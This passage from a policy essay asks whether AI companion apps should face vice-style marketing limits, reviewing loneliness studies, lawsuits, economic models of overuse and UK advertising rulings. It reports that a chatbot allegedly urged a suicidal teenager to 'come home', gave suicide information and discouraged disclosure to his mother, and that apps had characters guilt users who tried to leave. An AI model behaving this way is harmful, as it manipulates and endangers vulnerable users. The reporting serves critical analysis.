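The best evidence of benefit comes from Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of how companions respond to goodbyes. His paper with Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), found in user reviews and then in experiments that companions relieve loneliness. According to a review of research on attachment to chatbots, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief appeared again in a week-long experiment and seemed to come mainly from people feeling heard.

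This conflicts less with the British Columbia trial than it appears to. A person can feel better after each of fourteen chats and be just as lonely at the end of the fortnight, which is roughly what happened to the students who texted Sam. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warm settings lifted mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month and did not show up in people's health scores. The trials therefore provide evidence of relief that lasts for hours or perhaps days. Whether it leads to any benefit over months is unclear, because none of these experiments followed people for that long.

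In a six-week study described in the review on attachment, students assigned a wellness-oriented companion improved in emotional and general wellbeing relative to students who were not assigned it. The comparison group got nothing in its place, so part of the gain may have come from expecting to feel better. Still, the result suggests that a companion's effects depend partly on what the company builds it to do.

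A companion app that helps someone through a bad evening has benefited them, even if they are lonely again the next week, just as a good film can be worthwhile without curing loneliness. Short-lived relief counts against the apps only if the chat replaces something that would have helped for longer, such as seeing a friend.

### Lonely people seek out companions

Surveys can reach people who use companions for hours a day, but their findings are vulnerable to reverse causation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025). Users with small social networks who sought emotional support from the chatbots had lower wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The chatbots might have lowered their wellbeing, or people who already felt low might have sought support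 from the chatbots.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others use a companion, and that companions have no effect on loneliness.

| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Do not | 140 | 720 | 16% |

A survey would show loneliness to be more than two and a half times as common among users as among non-users, even though the product had no effect on it. Even a helpful product could look harmful in such a survey. Suppose companions helped a quarter of the 60 lonely users stop being lonely. That would leave 45 lonely people among the 140 users, or 32%, which is still twice the rate among non-users.

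Surveying the same people repeatedly lets researchers see which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study ran four surveys in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, and that between 26% and 30% of people said they used chatbots socially in each survey.

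Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, loneliness predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use in turn predicted more loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling more disconnected. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

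For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. These users are much closer to the people a marketing rule would be about. Use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year on. But people who used the chatbots intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (a link of about 0.15). Multiplied together, these links imply that someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would have wellbeing about a fortieth of a standard deviation lower through this indirect route.

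That is tiny, and the chatbots may not have caused it. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside that survey's questions on chatbot use and wellbeing. Chatting might have reduced time with friends, or people who had already lost touch with friends might have chatted more. The study also lost 63% of its sample, mostly because many participants had left the website that recruited them. The heaviest users were less likely to return, so if anyone was harmed by two or three hours of use a day, the study may well have missed them.

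In the same data, people who chatted intensively at the start used the chatbots more for companionship a year later and confided in them more. But 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using them, so quitting is fairly common even among people who had used the service for at least a month.

Kirk and colleagues surveyed British adults before their trial and found that a third had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support at some point during the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used a general assistant, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

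### Teenagers

Every trial and long-running study described above recruited adults. Surveys of teenagers measure how many use companions and what for, but can't show whether the companions harm them.

The most cited survey is by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and technology, and covered 1,060 American teenagers in 2025. Roughly three-quarters had used an AI companion at some point. Knox and colleagues note that 52% used one at least a few times a month. According to the review on attachment, only 12% had turned to one for emotional or mental health support.

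The larger numbers probably include a lot of casual use and ChatGPT use. In a late 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American teenagers said they used ChatGPT and 9% said they used Character.AI. Ibrahim and colleagues cite newer estimates that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults use chatbots for personal support. The Common Sense survey therefore doesn't show that half of teenagers have an AI friend. But even 9% of American teenagers is around two million people, and these surveys don't show how many of them use the app for hours a day.

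### The deaths and the lawsuits

The most serious evidence about minors comes from lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer III killed himself at 14. According to her complaint, he became attached over about ten months to a character based on a *Game of Thrones* heroine. He withdrew from his family and from basketball, had sexual conversations with chatbots, and told the character about his suicidal thoughts. In their last exchange, shortly before his death, the character urged him to "come home" to it.

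Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. He had started using ChatGPT for homework. The Raines allege that over the following months it became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide, discouraged him from letting his mother see the signs, and offered to help with a suicide note. OpenAI denied responsibility. It replied that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, which again raises the possibility of reverse causation, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

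In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and others that families had brought in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose or to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlements are poor evidence of what caused the deaths. No court decided that question in Garcia's case.

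The cases still matter because they show how a chatbot could contribute to a death. A character that stays in a romantic role while a 14-year-old talks about suicide is dangerous, whether or not the death would have happened without it. One well-documented case can be enough to establish that a kind of harm is possible, and a company can learn from it exactly what to fix.

Individual cases can't show how common the harm is. At roughly the world average suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 people a year, about 1,100 of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect on anyone. Some would have talked to a character in the week they died. Lawsuits could also understate the problem, since many families never see the chat logs, and a companion could make someone's life much worse without that person dying.

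In one of the few company-wide figures available, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to more than a million people a week. The figure does not measure whether the chatbot makes them better or worse. To find that out, a company would have to compare what happens to similar users who get different responses.

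Trials can't fill this gap either. If a companion did serious harm to one user in a thousand, about two of the 2,028 participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial would be expected to suffer it, which would hardly change the averages. Across Character.AI's users, the same rate would mean 12,000 people. A harm could easily be rare enough to go undetected in every trial so far and still affect the "substantial number" of people referred to in Premise 2.

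### Adults, vulnerable adults and minors

For most adults, trials have established that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day for a month has little or no effect on average wellbeing, that people often feel better straight after a chat, and that a warmer chatbot makes them more attached to it. Texting a person probably relieves loneliness more than texting a chatbot does, and a flattering chatbot probably makes people slightly less satisfied with their friends. The effect of two hours a day over a year is unknown. Character.AI's average user spends about that long on it each day, so premise 2 remains unproven for the use that matters most commercially.

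For vulnerable adults (those who are isolated, depressed or otherwise struggling), the best-supported finding is that loneliness leads people to chatbots. Some probably become dependent in a way they would rather not be. But we don't know whether companions leave this group better or worse off overall. Someone with no friends nearby has less human contact to lose and may gain more from being heard, as Dunn suggests, but they might also stop looking for friends. A trial could settle much of this by recruiting isolated adults, offering some an AI companion and others a weekly phone call, and following them for a year.

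Many minors use AI companions, and some of the conversations are ones that no responsible company would want a child to have. Such conversations have probably contributed to some deaths. Nobody knows the average effect on teenagers or how many come to serious harm. Researchers can't ethically assign 13-year-olds to hours of chat with a romantic character, but they could pay teenagers who already use companions heavily to take a few weeks off, as Zhao and colleagues did with adults. Until someone does, lawmakers deciding about minors have to weigh a severe harm of unknown frequency against benefits measured only in adults.

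## Whether companions belong with alcohol, tobacco and gambling

Governments don't restrict advertising for everything that hurts people. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and carmakers advertise almost everywhere. Part of the case for treating alcohol, tobacco and gambling differently is that many people drink, smoke and gamble more than they want to. Premise 3 is that companions do harm in the same way.

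### Why people use more than they want to

Economists explain this kind of overuse by present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to later consequences. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, illustrate it with potato chips. Buying a bag is worthwhile if the pleasure of eating it, v, is greater than the price p plus the later harm to health c. At the moment of choice, though, a person with present bias multiplies both p and c by a factor β, which is below 1, and buys whenever v is greater than β(c + p). If v falls between β(c + p) and c + p, the person buys a bag they would have decided against the day before.

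The same sum applies to a late-night chat with a companion. Suppose the chat brings a user 10 units of benefit now and 14 units of harm later, through lost sleep and a cancelled plan with a friend. If the user weights later harm at 0.6, the 14 feels like 8.4, so the chat seems worth 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 and the user opens the app. With the harm counted in full, the chat is worth 10 − 14 = −4. Economists call such harm an internality, because people impose it on their future selves without fully weighing it. A second user, who can sleep late and had no plans to cancel, might suffer only 4 units of later harm.

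| | Benefit now | Later cost | Later cost as felt | Value as felt | Full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 10 | 14 | 8.4 | +1.6 | −4 |
| Second user | 10 | 4 | 2.4 | +7.6 | +6 |

A rule that stopped both of them would leave the first user 4 points better off and the second 6 points worse off, so it would do good overall only if more than 60% of users were like the first. A small obstacle would do better. If opening the app took 2 points' worth of immediate effort, the first user wouldn't bother, and the second would carry on but be 2 points worse off. This would do good overall if more than a third of users were like the first.

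O'Donoghue and Rabin similarly conclude that a small tax greatly helps people with poor self-control and barely hurts the rest, who give up only purchases they hardly valued. If half the population gives later harm only 90% of its full weight, and the harm to health is valued at twice the product's price, the best tax in their model is about 15% of the price. They think bans on consumption are rarely the best policy.

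Advertising limits don't sort users as neatly as a tax does. Someone who never hears of companions can't show how much they would have valued one, so a limit on acquisition advertising could deprive the second user of the full 6. Limiting re-engagement messages, by contrast, would do little harm even if most users had perfect self-control, because these messages make the most difference to people who are close to indifferent about opening the app. A chat that feels barely worthwhile is worth about nothing to a person without present bias and leaves a present-biased person worse off.

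O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that present bias does more damage when people choose often and in small amounts, because a slight bias can tip the decision every day. A companion is always within reach, so its users face this kind of choice often. They can delete the app or set a time limit, and *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* notes that people who foresee temptation wouldn't need a tax if they could restrict their own future access. But such limits help only people who foresee the temptation. Those who don't are also easier to sell long contracts, such as a yearly companion subscription.

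### The rational addict

The main rival theory comes from Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They call a person potentially addicted to something if having more of it now leads the person to have more later. Addicts in their model foresee this and go ahead because the pleasure is worth it to them. Their examples include work, music, religion and "other people". They also expect divorce, bereavement and unemployment to start addictions, which fits the evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots. Such addicts may well be unhappy, but Becker and Murphy argue that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. On this theory, only harm to others gives a government reason to act.

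Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, tested whether smokers look ahead. They studied cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet introduced, and found that people smoked less as soon as they knew the tax was coming. That rules out the idea that smokers think only about today. But smokers who plan ahead and also have present bias would cut back early too, and their data could not show whether smokers have that bias.

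The theories lead to very different policies. Gruber and Köszegi put the cost that smokers impose on themselves at about $30 a pack, a hundred times the cost to others. They estimated that even modest present bias would justify a tax at least $1 a pack higher than the rational theory supports.

Evidence that people try to stop and fail helps us choose between the theories, and for smoking it is strong. Gruber reports in *The New Economics of Smoking* that eight in ten American smokers wanted to quit and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy compare such smokers to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and they expect a rational addict to try several methods before one works. This explains failed attempts fairly well, but not why anyone would pay to restrict their own future choices, since a person who trusts their own plan would gain nothing from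 the restriction.

We have only scattered signs of such a conflict among companion users. Some complain that their chatbot is clingy, and some who dated one struggled to leave. But Zhang and colleagues found that many Character.AI users do quit. We could learn a lot about premise 3 from a cheap survey of whether users would like to use their companion less and whether they have tried.

### Companions beside five other products

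The judgements in this table are rough, and those about companions rest on much less evidence than those about tobacco or alcohol.

| | Tobacco | Alcohol | Gambling | Video games | Social media | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Common; recognised disorder | Recognised disorder in a minority | Recognised disorder in a minority | Disorder recognised by the WHO | Compulsive use; no recognised disorder | Attachment common; no recognised disorder |
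| Severe harm | Early death | Early death, injury | Debt, suicide | Neglect of school, work and sleep | Lost sleep, depression; cause disputed | Possible role in suicide and psychosis; frequency unknown |
| Is harm concentrated in heavy users? | Partly; light smoking is also dangerous | Largely | Largely | Probably | Disputed | Unknown |
| Harm to others | Second-hand smoke | Violence, drink-driving | Family debt | Small | Bullying | Probably small |
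| Risk to the young | Most smokers start young | High | High | Moderate | Probably high | Probably high |
| Benefits | Small | Pleasure, sociability | Entertainment | Entertainment, skill, friends | Contact, information | Comfort, entertainment, practice at conversation |
| Safer version | Nicotine without smoke | Alcohol-free drinks | Play without stakes | Yes | Yes, by redesign | Probably, by redesign |

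Tobacco differs most from the other products, because it kills around half of the people who keep smoking and gives them little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Bernstein (2026) likens companions to tobacco in *From Bans to Recalls*, citing the US Surgeon General's comparison of poor social connection with smoking fifteen cigarettes a day. That comparison would apply to companions only if they made people much more isolated, and the trials so far have found small effects or none.

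Dependence on a companion also differs from dependence on a game or a social network. In the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the psychiatrist Vasiliu (2026) describes gaming disorder as centred on achievement and competition, and social media as a source of unpredictable feedback from many people. A chatbot replies immediately, every time, and in private. That might make it less like a slot machine than people assume, though repeatedly asking for a different reply in the hope of a better one is quite similar to pulling the lever again.

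A rule that covered only AI girlfriends and boyfriends might miss much of the problem, because romantic companions may not be the riskiest kind. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on 8,207 descriptions of interactions with companions, extracted from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. Posts about romantic partners often mentioned strong attachment and using the chatbot to change the user's mood. Posts about companions acting as coaches or guardians more often suggested damage to daily life and offline relationships, though users also credited these companions with practical help. People who post on such forums aren't typical users, and the researchers inferred signs of addiction from the text without diagnosing anyone.

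The comparison with vice goods is strongest for young people. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger smokers gave less thought to the future than older ones. Bernstein makes a similar point about companions, arguing that the parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop early in adolescence, while those that govern impulse control mature in the mid-twenties. If a 14-year-old weighted later costs at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the first user's chat would feel worth 4.4 instead of 1.6, and the small obstacle that stopped the adult would not be enough to stop the teenager.

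### What redesign can change

A tobacco company can't make nicotine less addictive, and most smokers have little use for a cigarette without it, whereas the maker of an AI companion can change how the product behaves very quickly.

Vasiliu's review gives two examples of how much a companion's features can matter. When Replika removed erotic role play, users described grief, anger and distress that resembled withdrawal. Vasiliu concludes that particular features, more than companionship itself, raise the risk of compulsive use. In the other example, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression spent about two hours a day with five virtual lovers he had created in ChatGPT, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace them with two non-romantic characters resembling caring sisters, and he improved over the next ten days. One patient is weak evidence, but cigarettes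 have no equivalent to this treatment, which changed the companions' characters while he continued to use them.

If a particular feature causes harm, a government can ban the feature, which protects existing users as well as people who might see an advertisement. Marketing limits make more sense for harms that nobody can trace to a feature, or as a way to encourage redesign. Bernstein argues that no company can make its companion safer alone, because it would lose users to competitors that hold their attention better. Letting companies advertise only safer designs would weaken that competitive pressure. Banning all advertising could strengthen it, because a company with a safer companion couldn't advertise that it was safer.

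Redesigning companions has limits too. Attachment and engagement peaked together in Kirk and colleagues' trial, so a company may struggle to reduce one without the other. Any judgement about a companion applies only until the company releases a new version. Changes can also hurt people who are already attached. According to TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted even by a machine can be meaningful*, some companies responded to China's new safety rules by disabling personality features, which left many users heartbroken.

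### Freedom and stigma

Adults are free to form attachments that other people think foolish. Nobody proposes to protect them from marrying unsuitable partners, for example. A government that discouraged AI companions would be judging people's private relationships, which is more intrusive than judging what they smoke. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that paternalism can harm people who were making no mistake, and that officials usually know less than individuals do about what those individuals want.

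Supporters of restriction can reply that an advertising rule leaves every adult free to download the app, and that the argument from present bias rests on users' own wishes. I think this reply succeeds only for people who want to use the product less. The restriction burdens contented users without benefiting them. The argument from freedom also counts against some marketing. A person who says goodnight has chosen to stop talking, and a company that sends a message meant to reverse that choice shows little respect for it.

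Classing companions with cigarettes could also stigmatise their users. Vasiliu notes that many Replika users describe the relationship as a response to loneliness, trauma or needs that nobody else was meeting. These users, and others like the autistic man Chen and Hiniker interviewed, could come to see their comfort as a vice and be less willing to tell a friend or a doctor about it.

How much stigma a rule creates depends on what it contains. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets were partly meant to make smoking unattractive, and similar warnings on companions would almost certainly shame users. But most countries forbid advertising prescription medicines to the public, and this doesn't stigmatise the patients who take them. Governments could limit the marketing of companions for the same reason, without labelling them a "vice good": the buyers may be vulnerable, and the seller knows more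 than they do.

### Moral panic and the missing diagnosis

In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, compares fears of addiction to companions with earlier fears about television, video games and social media. ITIF also argues in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) that bans would block legitimate uses, and it recommends better parental controls instead.

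The comparison is a good reason to demand evidence, because adults have often been wrong about what would harm young people. It can't settle the matter, because some alarms, such as those about cigarettes, were right. Social media is also an awkward example for ITIF. Scientists still dispute how much harm it does, but in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting a minor and causing her harm. The verdict concerned one young woman, so it is weak evidence about the average user. Television differs more fundamentally because a programme couldn't adapt to a single viewer who was about to switch it off.

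ITIF makes an exception for rewards that resemble gambling, such as tokens and loot boxes (prizes with unknown contents). It says these rewards exploit children's inability to recognise manipulation, and it calls rules against them a more reasonable approach than a ban. ITIF, a leading opponent of broad restriction, therefore accepts part of premise 3 for minors.

A further objection is that no such illness is officially recognised. Vasiliu notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, contains a chatbot disorder. Both contain gambling disorder. The ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, while the DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study.

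Research on chatbot addiction is weak. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" inconsistently, and mostly surveyed people only once. They also report that researchers disagree about whether dependence on AI is new or another form of problematic technology use. Vasiliu cites one study in which 17% of Chinese adolescents were dependent on AI, rising to 24% a semester later, and another in which 33% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates showed addictive patterns. These figures cover AI use in general, and relying on a chatbot for essays is a different problem from being in love with one.

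*Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) reports a concern among some scholars that loose talk of AI addiction trivialises clinical addiction. This is a reason to choose words carefully, but not a strong objection to premise 3. O'Donoghue and Rabin's argument applies to potato chips, though there is no recognised potato-chip disorder, and governments restricted gambling long before psychiatrists recognised a gambling disorder. Without a diagnosis, however, there is not yet an agreed way to count the people affected.

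### Acting before the evidence matures

Bernstein would shift the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show before launch that a companion stays within safety limits, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Because many companions are already on sale, she would start by recalling those that simulate relationships with minors until companies redesign them. Her model is the regulation of drugs and medical devices, which is stricter than tobacco law before a product goes on sale but more lenient afterwards, since a drug that passes its trials can stay on the market as a treatment.

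In her earlier Brookings commentary, *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), she concedes that studies of harm from companions are "just emerging". Branch (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend*, likewise says that the risks are poorly understood, but that the risks to vulnerable adolescents are increasingly hard to ignore. American Action Forum responds more cautiously to the same uncertainty, calling for more research on how companions affect different age groups to guide regulation.

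Waiting to regulate can also do harm, so the decision depends on how bad each mistake would be. If a government keeps companion advertising away from 14-year-olds and companions turn out to be harmless, some teenagers will discover them a few years later, whereas if it does nothing and they turn out to be dangerous, some of the harm will be permanent. An interviewee in TechRadar's *Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool* points out that we already limit cigarette advertising to children at the expense of tobacco companies' profits. Precaution is enough to justify a similar limit on advertising companions to minors.

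The evidence doesn't justify a comprehensive ban that covers adults. Trials have found almost no average harm to adults from light use, and isolated people could lose something that helps them. For adults, a precautionary rule should be narrow, expire after a few years unless lawmakers renew it, and require companies to collect the missing evidence. Studies of the necessary size are feasible. To be 95% confident that a serious harm affects fewer than one user in a thousand, a company would have to follow about 3,000 users and find no cases. If harm did appear, it would be harder to establish whether the companion caused it, which would require a comparison group.

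### Gambling as the closer match

Using a companion app is more like gambling than smoking in several ways. Neither involves a drug, and Treuer and Incze (2026) propose in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that heavy chatbot use could fit the framework of behavioural addiction without any intoxication. Online casinos and companion apps can both track each customer, adjust what they offer and message customers who start using them less. Many people gamble occasionally without trouble, and many seem to use companion apps in the same way. Some companion apps also contain gambling mechanics, such as Linky's slot-machine games.

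Companions differ from gambling mainly in how the company earns its money. A casino's income is its customers' losses, so it can't make the game harmless without giving up the business. A companion company that charges a flat subscription needs users to renew, but doesn't need them to chat for hours. A companion user's losses, in sleep or friendships, are also hard to measure, unlike a gambler's.

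Social media may be a better match than either, because it has real benefits, disputed harms and a design that can be changed. Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, looks to social media regulation for lessons about harmful content and addictive design. Those lessons are mostly about how companies build a product, and offer much less guidance on how they may promote it. Gambling law is a more useful model for promotion, though it suits some companions much better than others. An app that sells coins to raise a character's "intimacy" with the player, and offers a bonus for coming back the next day, has a good deal in common with an online casino, while a companion that charges a flat fee, offers no bonuses and doesn't object when the user leaves has very little.

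## How companion products are marketed and whom the marketing reaches

Restricting advertisements for AI companions would achieve little if nearly everyone found the apps some other way. We know a lot about what the advertisements contain and something about who sees them. Premise 4 depends on the advertisements attracting people who would not otherwise have used the apps, and there is much less evidence for this.

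### Advertisements on social media

In April 2024 Wired searched Meta's public library of advertisements and found more than 29,000 for "AI girlfriend" apps on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, according to Fox Business' *Ads on Facebook, Instagram for explicit 'AI girlfriends' prompt Meta crackdown*. The apps offered sexually explicit chat, and the advertisements showed scantily clad women in suggestive positions. At least 19,000 included "NSFW" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual), according to Movieguide's *Thousands of Ads for 'Explicit AI Girlfriends' Circulate on Meta, Report Finds*. Meta's policy already banned sexually suggestive advertising. The company told Wired it was reviewing the advertisements and removing those that broke the rules, Quartz reported.

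That figure counts advertisements, not viewers. One advertiser can upload the same video hundreds of times with small changes, and some versions reach almost nobody.

Similar advertisements kept appearing. In 2025 Indicator found that more than 2,000 advertisements for AI girlfriend apps and sites broke Meta's rules. In one, a character called Katie told viewers she was "created just for you" while the video showed a series of AI-generated women performing sex acts.

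Researchers at the University of Washington and Georgetown University found almost 150 advertisements on Meta for making a character who looks like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't" (Indicator, 2026). The same team tested 30 apps for a wider study, *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026), and found that 14 let users base a companion on a photograph. Five of those also let users control the character's body or clothing, which makes it easy to produce sexual images of a real person. The main victim is then the person in the photograph, who may never have used a companion. A government could ban such advertisements, and the feature itself, without deciding whether companions are vice goods.

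These findings probably make companion advertising look more sexual than it is, because Wired and Indicator were looking for explicit material. Advertisements that present a chatbot as a kind listener break no rules and get little press coverage. They may matter more if the main worry is that lonely people become dependent, but we know less about them.

### App stores, creators and subway posters

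App-store listings are also marketing, though they mostly reach people who are already looking for such apps. Rauh and colleagues quote Paradot's promise to "provide support, companionship, solace" and HiWaifu's offer of a "Virtual Wife". Brigham and colleagues found 489 companion apps by searching the Apple and Google stores for terms such as "AI girlfriend". Many of the 30 they tested advertised constant availability. Replika promised that "you'll always have someone to talk to", and AI Girlfriend Spicy Chat promised "Never get ghosted again". These promises will appeal most to lonely people, who are more likely to seek out chatbots.

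Age ratings do little to limit the audience. Of the 30 apps, 24 had an adult rating, but five of those never asked the user's age. Many of the others only asked users to give their age or confirm that they were over 18. Ratings can also differ between stores. In 2024 Linky was rated 17+ on Apple's store and "Parental Guidance recommended" on Google's.

Users do some of the marketing. Sixteen of the apps let people publish the characters they make, nine of these ranked characters or their creators on leaderboards, and three ran creator programmes with perks such as a verified badge. A creator who shares clips of a popular character elsewhere is promoting the app, often without legally being an advertiser. Some apps also benefit from the fame of people who may not have agreed to this. Brigham and colleagues found a companion with a real influencer's name and face on one app, and Indicator found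 crude imitations of at least a dozen well-known people on Linky.

The most conspicuous campaign has been for Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer and replies using Google's Gemini model. In September 2025 the company put more than 11,000 advertisements in New York subway cars, with slogans such as "I'll never bail on dinner plans". Its founder, Avi Schiffmann, told Fortune (2025) that the campaign cost $1 million. Riders tore down or defaced many of the posters. Schiffmann said he had expected this and had left white space for comments (Harrison Dupré, 2025, *Bad Friends*).

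Schiffmann also reported a large increase in website traffic and sales, according to Particle.news' *Friend’s NYC Subway Blitz Is Defaced as CEO Calls Backlash “Entertaining”*. But he told Fortune that by early October he had sold only about 3,000 pendants, for a little under $400,000. Even if the posters had led to every sale, the company would have spent about $330 on advertising for each pendant and taken in about $130. Some buyers may have come later, and such a stunt can also attract investors. Still, these figures are a reason not to judge an advertisement's effect by how many people notice it.

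Subway posters reach commuters of every age, so an audience threshold would apply very differently to them than to a listing in an adult section of an app store. A rule about engagement optimisation would also fit Friend poorly, because it makes its money by selling pendants, however little buyers talk to them.

### What the UK regulator has ruled

The clearest evidence that companion advertising reaches children comes from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the UK's advertising code. For *Online ad supply pathway of in app ads that harmfully objectify women*, the ASA created fictitious online profiles of children and adults and recorded the 5,923 advertisements they were shown in 14 mobile games over three months in 2024. Eight of the advertisements objectified women in a seriously offensive way. Two of these were for the companion app Linky, and both were shown to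 the profile of a girl, one in a flight simulator rated suitable for ages three and over and the other in a game rated 12.

In the first Linky advertisement, a woman asked viewers which of three virtual boyfriends she should break up with. One was "obsessively possessive" and a kidnapper. Another was "always needy and clingy", and tried to talk her out of seeing her friends. The second advertisement showed animated women in revealing clothes, including an 18-year-old prisoner begging an officer for her freedom. The ASA found that both clearly breached its code because they were irresponsible, were likely to cause serious offence and used harmful stereotypes of women. Linky's owner, Skywork AI, blamed an oversight in its review process and paused its UK advertising.

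The sample is too small to show how often children see such advertisements, and the ASA warns against using it that way. But the case shows that an app's adult rating doesn't keep its advertisements out of children's games. Skywork also thought clinginess would sell the product, though some users of other companions have complained about it.

The Linky finding came from the ASA's own monitoring. It has also upheld complaints from the public about at least five other apps.

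| Ruling | Where the advertisement ran | What it contained | Why it broke the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA on AI Persona | Mobile game, July 2024 | Role play with an "AI stepmom"; a "student" in school-style clothes | Objectified women; sexualised a character who seemed under 18 |
| ASA on Dialogue | Mobile game and Tumblr, April 2025 | A young woman on a bed: "I'm your AI girlfriend. I'm always here for you" | Objectified women; sexualised a character who seemed under 18 |
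| ASA on Aurai | YouTube, November 2025 | A cartoon bottle on top of a struggling juice carton; "just a friend who gets you" | Condoned sexual violence; swearing |
| ASA on SoulTalk | TikTok, January 2026 | Cropped images implying sex acts, presented as a photo to accept or decline; "24/7 chat about whatever you want" | Objectified women |
| ASA on Candy AI | Facebook, May 2026 | "Create your perfect AI girlfriend"; "control her"; "She never ignores and always wants your attention" | Presented women as submissive; objectified women |

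All five ads broke rule 1.3, on social responsibility, and rule 4.1, on harm and offence. Aurai's also broke rule 4.4, on condoning violence. The other four broke rule 4.9, on harmful gender stereotypes, and two of them, AI Persona's and Dialogue's, also broke rule 4.8, which forbids sexual portrayals of anyone who seems to be under 18.

EverAI, the company behind Candy AI, argued that "control her" referred to choosing a character's features from a menu, and offered to change it to "control your experiences". The ASA replied that viewers would connect the phrase with the promise that "She will do anything for you". It concluded that the advertisement presented being controllable, always available and obedient as virtues in a woman, and so reinforced a harmful stereotype.

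The ruling was about how the advertisement portrayed women, and the ASA didn't consider whether a partner who "always wants your attention" might encourage dependence. An advertisement making the same promise about a boyfriend or a friendly robot might well have been acceptable. UK gambling advertisements, by contrast, may not present betting as an escape from loneliness. These cases support enforcing existing standards of decency, but provide little precedent for treating companions as vice goods.

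### Claims about health

In January 2025 three American campaign groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, to investigate Replika's maker, Luka. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) alleges that Luka promised therapeutic benefits that no clinical evidence supported, misstated scientific research and used testimonials from people who didn't exist. It also alleges that Luka aimed some advertisements at teenagers, although Replika is officially for adults. Replika did not respond when Time asked about the allegations.

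Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, doubted that the FTC would be receptive to the complaint. The agency's incoming head, Andrew Ferguson, had argued a few months earlier that regulators should not consider the potential emotional harm of targeted ads. But false testimonials are deceptive whatever their emotional effect, so the complaint doesn't depend on changing his mind.

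Experiments have found that companions can relieve loneliness for hours, so a company could truthfully advertise comfort on a bad evening, but that evidence wouldn't support advertising a treatment for depression. A rule against unsupported health claims would allow the first advertisement and prohibit the second. It would cover advertising to both adults and minors, and nobody would have to show that companions are addictive.

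A marketing restriction could miss claims that a chatbot makes during a conversation. In June 2025 more than 20 organisations complained about characters that pose as mental health professionals on platforms such as Character.AI and those run by Meta (Consumer Federation of America, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation*, 2025). A character that claims to be a licensed therapist may mislead a user at least as badly as a false advertisement would.

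### Selling inside the conversation

Companies can also market to people who already use their apps. Brigham and colleagues found that some apps sent notifications that looked like messages from a companion. When the tester tried to leave a chat, two apps showed an appeal from the character suggesting that leaving would be "cruel". Anna AI Sweetheart gave users one "gem" of in-app currency for every five minutes they spent in the app.

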